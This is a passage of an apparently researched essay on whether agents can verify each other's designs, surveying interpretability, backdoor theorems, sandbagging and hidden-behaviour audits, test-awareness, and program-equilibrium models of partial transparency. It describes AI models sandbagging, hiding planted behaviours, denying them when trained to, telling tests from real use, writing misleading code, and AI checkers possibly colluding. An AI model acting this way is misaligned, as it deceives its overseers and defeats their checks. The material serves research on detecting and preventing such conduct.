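The policy requires the coral-grower to look, and it works best if the agents have similar ideas about what is fair. Suppose each believes it deserves 6 units and the other deserves 4. When one demands 6, the other has to refuse more than a third of the time to make the demand unprofitable. They can then lose a large part of what they could have shared, even if each has predicted the other perfectly and neither has tried to cheat.

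## What inspection finds in learned systems

The programs that logicians can prove things about are a few lines long, and someone wrote each line for a reason. A neural network's design is mostly a long list of learned weights. The network turns its input into numbers, then multiplies and adds them using the weights, layer after layer, until the last layer gives an action. Anyone who has the weights and the short program that applies them can work out what the network does with any input, or the odds of each output if it picks at random. But training produced the weights by repeatedly adjusting them towards values that scored better, and nobody divided the computation into cases or decided what any single weight was for.

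Suppose the coral-grower cooperates in tests but will defect in the real trade. If the coral-grower is an ordinary program, that rule may be written in one line, and a prime-seeker that finds the line will refuse the trade and keep the sea. If the coral-grower is a neural network, the same behaviour may come from tiny adjustments to millions of weights that also have other functions, and the rule may not be written in any one place.

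The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has tried to explain how networks work from their weights. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks of 8 to 1,408 weights, each of which performs a small algorithmic task. The largest one that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights, and ARC doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the others. A language model with 70 billion weights is about two billion times as large as the 32-weight network. The prime-seeker may not need a full explanation, since it wants to know about a single decision, but it does need to know that nothing else in the network will change that decision.

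### What cryptography shows about hiding

An agent can also deliberately obfuscate its design, rewriting its program so that it does the same thing but its text is hard to understand. A reader of a perfectly obfuscated program could learn nothing from the text beyond what they could learn by running it. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. For some programs, anyone who has the text, however scrambled, can quickly work out a fact that no feasible number of trial runs would reveal. The inspector in this theorem can use only efficient methods, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size.

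The theorem is of limited help to the prime-seeker because it rules out a method that hides everything in every program, while a deceiver needs to hide only one thing in one program. Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, which is that no efficient reader should be able to tell which of two programs a scrambled text came from if both are the same size and behave identically on every input. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this, assuming that several well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

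An inspector can refuse to deal with any agent whose program looks scrambled. This policy doesn't work well for neural networks, because an honest network is about as hard to read as a deceptive one.

A backdoor is built-in behaviour that a system shows only when given a chosen trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval program. The company could build in a backdoor and then sell applicants a service that changes a few unimportant digits in their forms so that the program approves them. The paper proves two theorems about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

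In the first case, the bank can run the program on as many inputs as it has time for but cannot inspect its internals. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can add a backdoor to any such program, and the bank has no efficient way to find even one input on which the altered program and the original give different outputs. The bank's accuracy tests will therefore give the same results for both.

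In the second, the bank sees the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the company claims to have used in training. Even so, no efficient test can tell whether there is a backdoor noticeably better than guessing. This theorem covers only two training methods, both much simpler than those behind current AI systems. It also assumes that certain problems are hard, such as finding a tightly connected group that someone has hidden in a large random network.

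If those assumptions are true, being cleverer does not help an inspector, because the theorems cover every efficient method, including ones no human has thought of. But nobody has proved the assumptions, and a superintelligence might find a fast way to solve the problems. The theorems also do not show that a design as complicated as a superintelligence's could contain a backdoor of the second kind. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open which other training methods allow one.

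The paper also considers ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the company trained the program correctly with them. It could train the program a little further, but backdoors of the first kind can survive this. Or it could add random noise to each application, which works only if the bank knows roughly how large the trigger's changes will be. The prime-seeker and the other agent could also agree on exactly what input the deciding machine will receive, since a backdoor does nothing until its trigger arrives. This requires control over everything that reaches the machine, including something as ordinary as the time, which a deceiver might use as the trigger.

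The newest theoretical result favours the inspector. Attackers often plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour they want. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if the secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels on such examples, an inspector can recover a close approximation of it. If training on the attacker's examples taught the rule to a network, training on similar examples will teach it to the inspector's network too. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule this way if it is too hard for the inspector to learn.

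In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and the inspector's success rose together when the secret rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The inspector in this theorem needs the weights, the training procedure and as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used. In the trade of sea for processors, the prime-seeker might not see an example until the coral-grower keeps the processors. The theorem also does not cover an attacker who tampers with the random numbers, chooses the training inputs to suit the secret or writes the weights directly. A superintelligence that edits its own weights could do all three.

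### Blind audits

Researchers have also tested inspection by hiding things in real models and asking others to find them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute over "sandbagging", where a model conceals how capable it is. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

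In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' answers, try any prompts they liked and examine activations, the numbers a network computes while producing an answer. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

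Training was the best tool. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes also improved the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues also say their game was too small to yield reliable error rates. The method would be hard to use on the coral-grower, because it relies on test questions with right answers to train on, and the prime-seeker wants to know what the coral-grower will do if nobody retrains it.

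Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests or praising only researchers at one company. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. In each attempt, it questioned the model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

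| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus answers from a copy altered to be more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus reports from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
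| Conversation, plus a helper that makes the model continue ordinary text | 58.0% |

The three best methods needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that read or alter activations improved results on some models and worsened them on others. For example, the copies altered to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. The results also depended heavily on a model's training. The average success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations, with the stronger training. In the second group, no tool raised the rate more than 2.1 percentage points above that of ordinary conversation.

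Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, and the investigator knew this, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms. False alarms matter to the prime-seeker because if it rejects honest agents as often as dishonest ones, its inspection doesn't help it tell them apart.

Tools that look for one kind of secret do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produced the same output when triggered, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

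The scanner relies on a model reproducing memorised pieces of the data used to plant its backdoor, which doesn't always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. When the model wrote freely 512 times, only one passage had anything to do with the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes that further training made to a model's weights with the changes in clean models. This method flagged every backdoor in the experiments, but it also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Correcting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. The prime-seeker would have difficulty using such a method, because it has no collection of honest coral-growers for comparison.

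#### How far the audits generalise

Researchers planted all these secrets deliberately, and the planting can affect what an audit finds. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two public collections of such models. In one, the original training had lowered the quality of ordinary conversation to 85.7% of its earlier level and had made the models' written reasoning easy to tell apart from the unaltered model's. In the other, a tool that translates a network's intermediate computation into words revealed more about the hidden behaviour in models that had kept more of their general ability. Auditing a damaged model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, while other training methods leave obvious traces in the activations that make tools look better.

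*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that arose by itself, rather than planted secrets. For example, the language model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b". They collected many such cases, then asked another AI model to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour.

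Three tools for reading activations did not improve the predictions, though all three had helped in earlier audits. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. When a change to the prompt altered the behaviour, one tool produced an explicit description of the cause only 0.6% of the time. The prime-seeker would gain little from learning that the coral-grower represents both "test" and "cooperate" without learning whether one leads to the other.

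### Rare behaviour

An inspector can also miss a behaviour because it seldom occurs. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), estimating the probability of a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses may take around a million samples. The prime-seeker can ignore random defection this rare in a single trade, but not in an agent that has promised to keep the peace through billions of decisions.

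The paper proposes a method that needs fewer samples. The method pauses a model's responses partway through, sorts them into groups, and devotes more of the remaining effort to those that seem to be heading towards the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a related approach to estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling can. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that finding one failure does not show how likely failures are, which an inspector needs to know to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

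These methods depend on signs that a response is getting closer to the event, and a good trigger may give none. Suppose the coral-grower defects only when it sees a certain string of 20 random letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so an inspector that had tried a billion every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 2% of them. If a string with 19 correct letters has no more effect than one with none, a cleverer search can't use partial matches to find the trigger.

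Another approach calculates probabilities from a network's weights without running the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for simple networks and suggests that the idea could eventually help developers train models to avoid dangerous events that never occur during training. So far, the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, whose weights are still random.

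### What models report about themselves

The prime-seeker could also ask the coral-grower about itself, but the coral-grower may not know the answer, even if it wants to be truthful. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. The models improved substantially and did about as well as a stronger outside model that read the same transcripts.

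To check whether the models had used any inside knowledge, the researchers then trained two models to predict both themselves and each other from the same kind of evidence. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign that either had private access to its own workings. The researchers also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. These explanations helped weak readers predict the models but misled strong readers, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

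Models' reports about their own internal states are also unreliable. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted the pattern of activations for a particular concept into a model and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, identified the concept about 20% of the time.

In AuditBench, many models readily admitted their hidden behaviour when asked, until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. They then rarely confessed but still behaved the same way. A denial from the coral-grower would therefore be weak evidence, since whoever shaped its behaviour could also have shaped its answers.

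*Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a way around this. The researchers train many copies of a model to have different known behaviours, then train a small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They can attach the same add-on to a copy whose behaviour they don't know. To use this method, the prime-seeker would need a family of similar agents to train on and permission to modify the coral-grower.

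#### Written reasoning and awareness of tests

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an inspector can read it. Karvonen and colleagues studied such models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning. In some cases the reasoning misrepresented the cause. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without writing any reasoning about it.

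Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one test and one case of real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a model that ranks 83% of pairs correctly would judge about 75% of single cases correctly. With the standard payoffs, that is the accuracy at which deception starts to benefit a coral-grower that faces one test.

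That study measured what models can do when asked. It is harder to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Claude Mythos 5 use activation-reading tools to look for this unspoken awareness. But there is no independent way to check what the tools find, so the reports mostly hedge their examples.

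### Language models that read each other's programs

Inspection works much better when the design is a short program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, o4-mini was still right 84% of the time, so it wasn't relying only on the names. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict.

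In a second experiment, the researchers had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code. After every match, each copy saw what the other had submitted and could rewrite its own program. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped.

The deceptive models tried hardest to exploit their opponents, and only they regularly wrote misleading code, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative models lost a few points to them. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types spread, both all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the models whose only objective was their score took over.

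These results are weak evidence about a single trade. Each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when the models had found that simple strategies such as tit for tat did well. Also, nobody could submit a false program.

Other researchers have a language model read the strategies during the game. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), strategies are written in ordinary prose and interpreted by a language model. According to the paper, analysing programs proved so fragile in the 2013 LessWrong tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' policies. A language model can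 recognise the same idea in different words, which Howard's MIRROR could not. But its interpretation lacks the certainty of a proof, and an opponent can write its strategy to exploit the model's mistakes.

### Better readers against better hiders

The inspectors and designers in these experiments were all people or present-day AI models. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent inspectors to read designs that humans can't, and there is some evidence that reading improves with ability. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test with meaningless names, a small model (7 billion weights) that answered immediately was right 44% of the time, about half as often as o4-mini, which reasons before it answers.

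But designers improve too, and one who wants to deceive has the advantage of knowing what to hide, while an inspector has to look everywhere. In AuditBench, a fairly simple change in training made hidden behaviour much harder to find, and the available tools did not make up the difference. If the assumptions of cryptography are correct, a superintelligent inspector would be no better than a human at detecting the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

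However, a designer has this advantage only if it can do as it likes. Kaneko's theorem shows that a designer that can only choose training labels doesn't have it. Letting the inspector supply the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues propose, would remove another opportunity for concealment. Since the prime-seeker can refuse to trade, it can insist on a design that leaves little room to hide anything. An honest coral-grower would have a reason to agree if it stood to gain more from the trade than it would use up in rebuilding itself. The evidence so far suggests that an inspector should not expect to find a well-hidden secret in a finished network from a stranger. It doesn't show that two agents who both want to be readable would fail to make themselves so.

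### Moving decisions into verifiable code

An AI system is easier to inspect if its important decisions are made outside the neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using neural networks to discover useful knowledge and methods, then rewriting these as ordinary programs, each with a mathematical proof that it meets a stated requirement. They expect that the programs running powerful systems will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of networks look too messy to verify. As with Lean, a small program (one existing checker is 300 lines long) can check such a proof no matter who wrote it, so even a deceptive superintelligence could supply one.

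People have proved by hand that a few systems are correct, including seL4, the core of an operating system, but this took enormous effort. AI is making it easier. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems given only the requirement produced working code with a valid proof 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The success rate for proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

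It is less clear how much of what a network has learned can be rewritten this way. People can write instructions for some of their skills, though a cat can't write down how it catches a mouse. Tegmark conjectures that the share of its skills a mind can write down grows with its intelligence, so a superintelligence could write down a great deal. If he is wrong, an agent that acted only through verified programs would give up some of its abilities.

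For the trade of sea for processors, the program could be very small. Like DupocBot, it would cooperate if it found a proof that the other program would cooperate, so it would hand over the processors if it could prove that the prime-seeker's program would hand over the sea. This requirement is short, and both agents could agree on it. A promise not to attack for a thousand years is much harder to state precisely. If the requirement leaves out some way of doing harm, a program can provably satisfy it and still do that harm.

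As with readable representatives, the agents would still need attestation or a jointly built machine to ensure that the verified program, and not the coral-grower's network, controls the processors.

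## Cooperating when some doubt remains

Suppose the prime-seeker has read the coral-grower's design, tested it and checked the machine, but has not proved what the coral-grower will do. It still has to decide about the sea, so it needs to know how much doubt it can accept.

### How much certainty cooperation needs

Let *p* be the probability that the coral-grower is a conditional cooperator, and assume that otherwise it always defects. Let *q* be the probability that a conditional cooperator correctly predicts the prime-seeker's choice.

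If the prime-seeker cooperates, the coral-grower cooperates in return only if it is a conditional cooperator and predicts correctly, which has probability *pq*. The prime-seeker gets 2 if this happens and −1 otherwise. Its average payoff is 2*pq* − (1 − *pq*), or 3*pq* − 1.

If the prime-seeker defects, the coral-grower gives up its processors only if it is a conditional cooperator and predicts wrongly, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*). The prime-seeker gets 3 in that case and 0 otherwise, so its average payoff is 3*p*(1 − *q*).

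Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3*pq* − 1 ≥ 3*p*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *p*(6*q* − 3) ≥ 1. If *q* is one half or less, the left side is never positive, so the prime-seeker should defect whatever *p* is. If *q* is greater than one half, the prime-seeker should cooperate when *p* is at least 1/(6*q* − 3).

| Chance that a conditional cooperator predicts correctly (*q*) | Smallest *p* at which cooperation pays |
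|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 2/3 | 1 |

When *q* is below 2/3, the formula gives a number greater than 1. This means that even if the partner is certain to be a conditional cooperator, it makes too many mistakes to be worth cooperating with.

In the earlier example about self-descriptions, the prime-seeker began with a *p* of 0.3, which is too low to justify cooperating even if the coral-grower never makes a mistake. If only one deceiver in ten could have made the coral-grower's claim, *p* rises to 0.81, and the prime-seeker should cooperate if *q* is at least about 0.71.

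Put more simply, the prime-seeker loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 if the coral-grower cooperates, so cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the coral-grower will cooperate by at least one third. The same fraction appeared in the example based on Halpern and Pass's firms, where a plan to defect had to leak with a probability above one third.

The prime-seeker's choice has this effect only if the coral-grower responds to the prime-seeker's actual design. If the coral-grower responds only to the file it received, the prime-seeker can send a cooperative file, keep the sea, and still be as likely to receive cooperation as an honest agent. The same problem arises if the coral-grower predicts cooperation 90% of the time, whoever it meets. It is then right about 90% of cooperators but only 10% of defectors, so defecting doesn't reduce the prime-seeker's chance of receiving the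 processors.

The threshold is higher if betrayal is more harmful. Suppose the prime-seeker loses *L* instead of 1 when it cooperates and the coral-grower defects, while the other payoffs stay the same. By the same calculation, *p* must then be at least *L*/((*L* + 5)*q* − 3).

| Loss from betrayal (*L*) | Smallest *p* if *q* = 1 | Smallest *p* if *q* = 0.9 | Smallest *q* if *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
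| 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | none is enough | 0.98 |

An agent that could lose everything if betrayed needs a partner that is almost certainly honest and almost never misreads it. An honest partner that reads other agents correctly 90% of the time may be good enough for the trade of sea for processors, but not for an agreement to disarm.

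These calculations treat *p* as a fixed fact about the coral-grower, but the coral-grower is making the same calculation about the prime-seeker. Two honest agents that each give the other a 30% chance of being honest will both defect. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, raised a related objection to Gauthier's argument for cooperation. He allowed for cooperators being exploited by accident and worked out how visible people's dispositions have to be, but he argued that the result may apply only to a single rational actor joining a population of simple rule-followers. When both sides choose their designs strategically, the analysis has to include both choices.

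### Programs that act on beliefs

Under partial transparency, each agent gets some evidence about the other's design, but not enough to identify it. Duclaux and colleagues extend program equilibrium to this case. Each program receives a belief instead of its opponent's source code. The belief lists the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. The opponent's true program determines the belief, but several programs may produce the same belief.

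If every program produces the same belief, nobody learns anything, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If each belief gives the true program a probability of 1, the programs are fully transparent to each other.

DupocBot reads its opponent's source code and defects unless it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues' version works from a list of programs the opponent might be, each with a probability. It adds up the probabilities of the programs it can prove would cooperate with it, and cooperates if the total reaches a set threshold, which they call its caution. Suppose the caution is 0.8, the programs it can prove would cooperate have a total probability of 0.85, and a program that always defects has the other 0.15. The new DupocBot then cooperates, and gets a payoff of −1 if its opponent is the defector.

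The original DupocBot could never be exploited in this way. Another, less obvious weakness of the new version is that its proofs assume each candidate knows exactly which program it faces, while the real opponent also has only a belief about which program it faces. The opponent may therefore defect even if DupocBot has identified it correctly.

### Deviations that nobody can detect

Some evidence about a design doesn't help agents cooperate, however much of it they have. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with another that looks the same to its opponent and makes whichever move the player wants. They prove that if both players can do this, the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are the equilibria of the ordinary game.

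To see why, suppose the two agents have submitted programs that cooperate with each other. The coral-grower would get 3 instead of 2 if it kept its processors while the prime-seeker still gave up the sea. By assumption, the coral-grower can submit another program that keeps the processors and produces the same belief in the prime-seeker's program. Since its input is unchanged, the prime-seeker's program still gives up the sea. The coral-grower gains by switching, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

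The same argument works in any game. If a player's move is not the best reply to the other player's move, the player can switch to a program that makes a better move without changing what the other does. So in equilibrium, each move must be a best reply to the other, which is the definition of an ordinary equilibrium. Every ordinary equilibrium also remains possible, because if both programs make those moves regardless of what they learn, neither player has a reason to switch. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection.

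Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails if even one agent can deviate undetectably. If only the coral-grower can do so, it defects in any equilibrium, and the prime-seeker then does better by defecting too than by giving up the sea and getting nothing in return.

Duclaux and colleagues apply this to tests in which an inspector sees only how a program responds to certain inputs. The program's owner can change its response to every other input without affecting the results, so such tests deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish the real situation from a test. A hidden backdoor creates the same problem. The prime-seeker may know almost everything about the coral-grower's network, but that knowledge can't support cooperation if the coral-grower can always add a trigger without changing any of the evidence.

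The theorem requires the two programs to look exactly the same. If the other agent would sometimes detect a switch to defection, cooperation may still be possible. For this to work with the standard payoffs, the switch has to reduce the other agent's chance of cooperating by at least one third.

### An experiment with eight programs

To study the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues calculated what happens when eight programs interact at different levels of transparency. One program always cooperates and another always defects. Four decide by simulating their opponent against other programs. For example, one simulates its opponent playing against the program that always cooperates, then copies the opponent's move. The other two are DupocBot and CupodBot. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect.

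A program's belief gives more probability to candidates that resemble its true opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways. For behavioural signals, they compared what two programs do against each of the eight programs, so two that act differently against only one count as close. For syntactic signals, they counted the changes needed to turn the structure of one program's source code into the other's.

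The transparency scale measures the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. At 0, the signal leaves eight candidate programs equally likely, and at 1 it identifies the opponent. A transparency of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs.

For each level of caution, the researchers increased transparency in steps of 0.01 to find the lowest value at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

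| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appears. When Duclaux and colleagues repeated their population simulations, no population reached full cooperation at 0.47, and all did at 0.48. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ended in mutual defection at or above the threshold.

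At a caution of 1, a program cooperates only if it would cooperate with every candidate on its list. Without full transparency, the list always includes the program that always defects, even if its probability is tiny. So only a program that cooperates with everyone still cooperates, and other programs can exploit it.

Outcomes did not always change smoothly as transparency increased. At a caution of 0.9, for example, the simulated populations never settled when transparency was between 0.34 and 0.37. They cycled among four programs, and about a fifth of their encounters ended in mutual cooperation.

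#### How far the result extends

The thresholds depend on which programs take part. Duclaux and colleagues tried three other sets of programs, but only with full transparency. Full cooperation was an equilibrium in all of them. But when they added two programs that each defect against only one opponent, 2.5% of the simulated populations failed to reach it. One of the new programs defected against DupocBot but cooperated with the program that always defects, which gave the always-defecting program an advantage over DupocBot. The prime-seeker does not have a list of eight programs that it knows includes the coral-grower, and it has no reason to think that all possible designs are equally likely.

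The thresholds also depend on unproved cases. When DupocBot meets either of two other programs in the set, the outcome depends on whether any proof that a search fails is short enough for DupocBot to find. The table assumes that none is. If one is, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but for the more cautious programs it also appears in separate ranges at low transparency, so a small increase in transparency could end cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues do not claim that more transparency always helps, because a better signal makes cheating easier to detect but also changes how each program responds.

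The signals in the experiment were also unusually trustworthy. Whenever transparency is above zero, the belief gives the true opponent a higher probability than any other program, so a program that bet on the most likely candidate would identify its opponent every time, even when the evidence is weak. A deceptive coral-grower would try to make the prime-seeker most confident in a design the coral-grower doesn't have.

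Duclaux and colleagues are interested in these thresholds partly because they want to prevent cooperation. Some proposals for controlling AI rely on systems that check or argue against each other, but these systems could collude against the people who use them. Limiting what the systems can learn about each other might keep them below the threshold.

### Seeing only how alike two agents are

An agent may be able to find out how closely another's design resembles its own without learning much else about it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which each owner submits a policy that receives a single number, the difference between the two policies. The number, which might come from a mediator, has to measure how differently they make this particular decision.

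In the main example, each policy has a threshold. It sees the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy, and cooperates if this number is no greater than its own threshold. The payoffs are the standard ones with 1 added to each, which doesn't affect anyone's choices.

If both thresholds are 1, the difference is zero and the error is never more than 1, so both agents always cooperate and get 2 each in the standard payoffs. Suppose the coral-grower lowers its threshold to 0.9 so that it can defect more often. The difference is then 0.1, so the coral-grower cooperates only if the error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time, and the prime-seeker cooperates if the error is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. The coral-grower's average payoff falls to 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9, because lowering its threshold also made the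 two policies more different, and the prime-seeker cooperates less often as a result.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, as are pairs of equal thresholds between 0 and 1, where both agents cooperate some of the time. But every equilibrium in this example treats the two agents equally, whereas full transparency allows unfair bargains. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in a class of symmetric games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. They assume that the measure of difference meets certain conditions, including that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does.

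They also prove that with a suitable measure of difference, one number can support every outcome that full transparency can. But the proof uses a custom measure, which is 0 for one chosen pair of policies and 1 if either owner submits anything else. Someone has to build such a measure and persuade both agents that it is accurate. If the coral-grower can change its decision without changing the number, the theorem about undetectable deviations applies.

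Agents may also have trouble learning to use the number. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, letting each in turn adapt to the other. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. The networks cooperated almost fully after this initial training, but partly unlearned it once they began adapting to each other. In 26 of these runs, they reached an equilibrium with partial cooperation. Across all 28, they averaged a little over half of the possible gain from cooperating.

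#### Language models and similarity scores

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave language models a similarity score, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and never at 100%, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers told it which test the score came from. The researchers sampled each decision only ten times.

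Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues built a theory on a similar idea, in which an agent considering a change of strategy expects the other to make the same change with a certain probability. With their payoffs, full cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind when that probability is above one half. The same calculation with the standard payoffs gives a threshold of one third.

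The source of the score had little effect on how often the models cooperated. They cooperated about as much when it supposedly measured similarity in personality or moral judgement as when it measured how the models played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one condition, the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how another model will play. Only two of the five models in this part of the study accounted for this, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

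Models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. They often gave different answers on a hard exam, but still rated another model as highly similar after reading its answers and explanations. A deceiver could exploit either mistake by inventing a score or writing explanations in a familiar style. Kundu and colleagues note that future models may examine the basis of a score more critically. A superintelligence probably would, but it would still need a score that changes when the other agent's decision changes.

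### Smaller stakes and staged exchange

If the prime-seeker can't reduce its doubt enough, it can try to arrange a trade that requires less certainty. The simplest idea is to trade less, such as a tenth of the sea for a tenth of the processors.

Making the trade smaller doesn't change the threshold if every payoff shrinks in proportion. The prime-seeker would gain 0.2 from mutual cooperation and lose 0.1 from betrayal, so with a partner that never misreads it, it would still need *p* to be at least one third. But a mistake would do less harm. A smaller trade does lower the threshold if large losses are disproportionately bad, as they are for an agent that would be ruined by losing the whole sea but might easily survive losing a tenth of it.

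The agents could then make ten such trades in a row and stop if either fails to deliver. This helps the prime-seeker in a way a single trade can't, because the coral-grower can respond to what the prime-seeker has done without having to predict what it will do.

Suppose that the coral-grower either cooperates until the prime-seeker defects or always defects, and that *p* is the probability that it is the cooperative type. If the prime-seeker cooperates until the other side defects, it gets 2 from the cooperative type and loses 0.1 to the defector. If it defects from the start, it gets 0.3 from the cooperative type and nothing from the defector. Cooperating is better when 2*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) is greater than 0.3*p*, or when *p* is above 1/18 (about 0.056), so the prime-seeker can start trading even if it thinks its partner is probably a defector.

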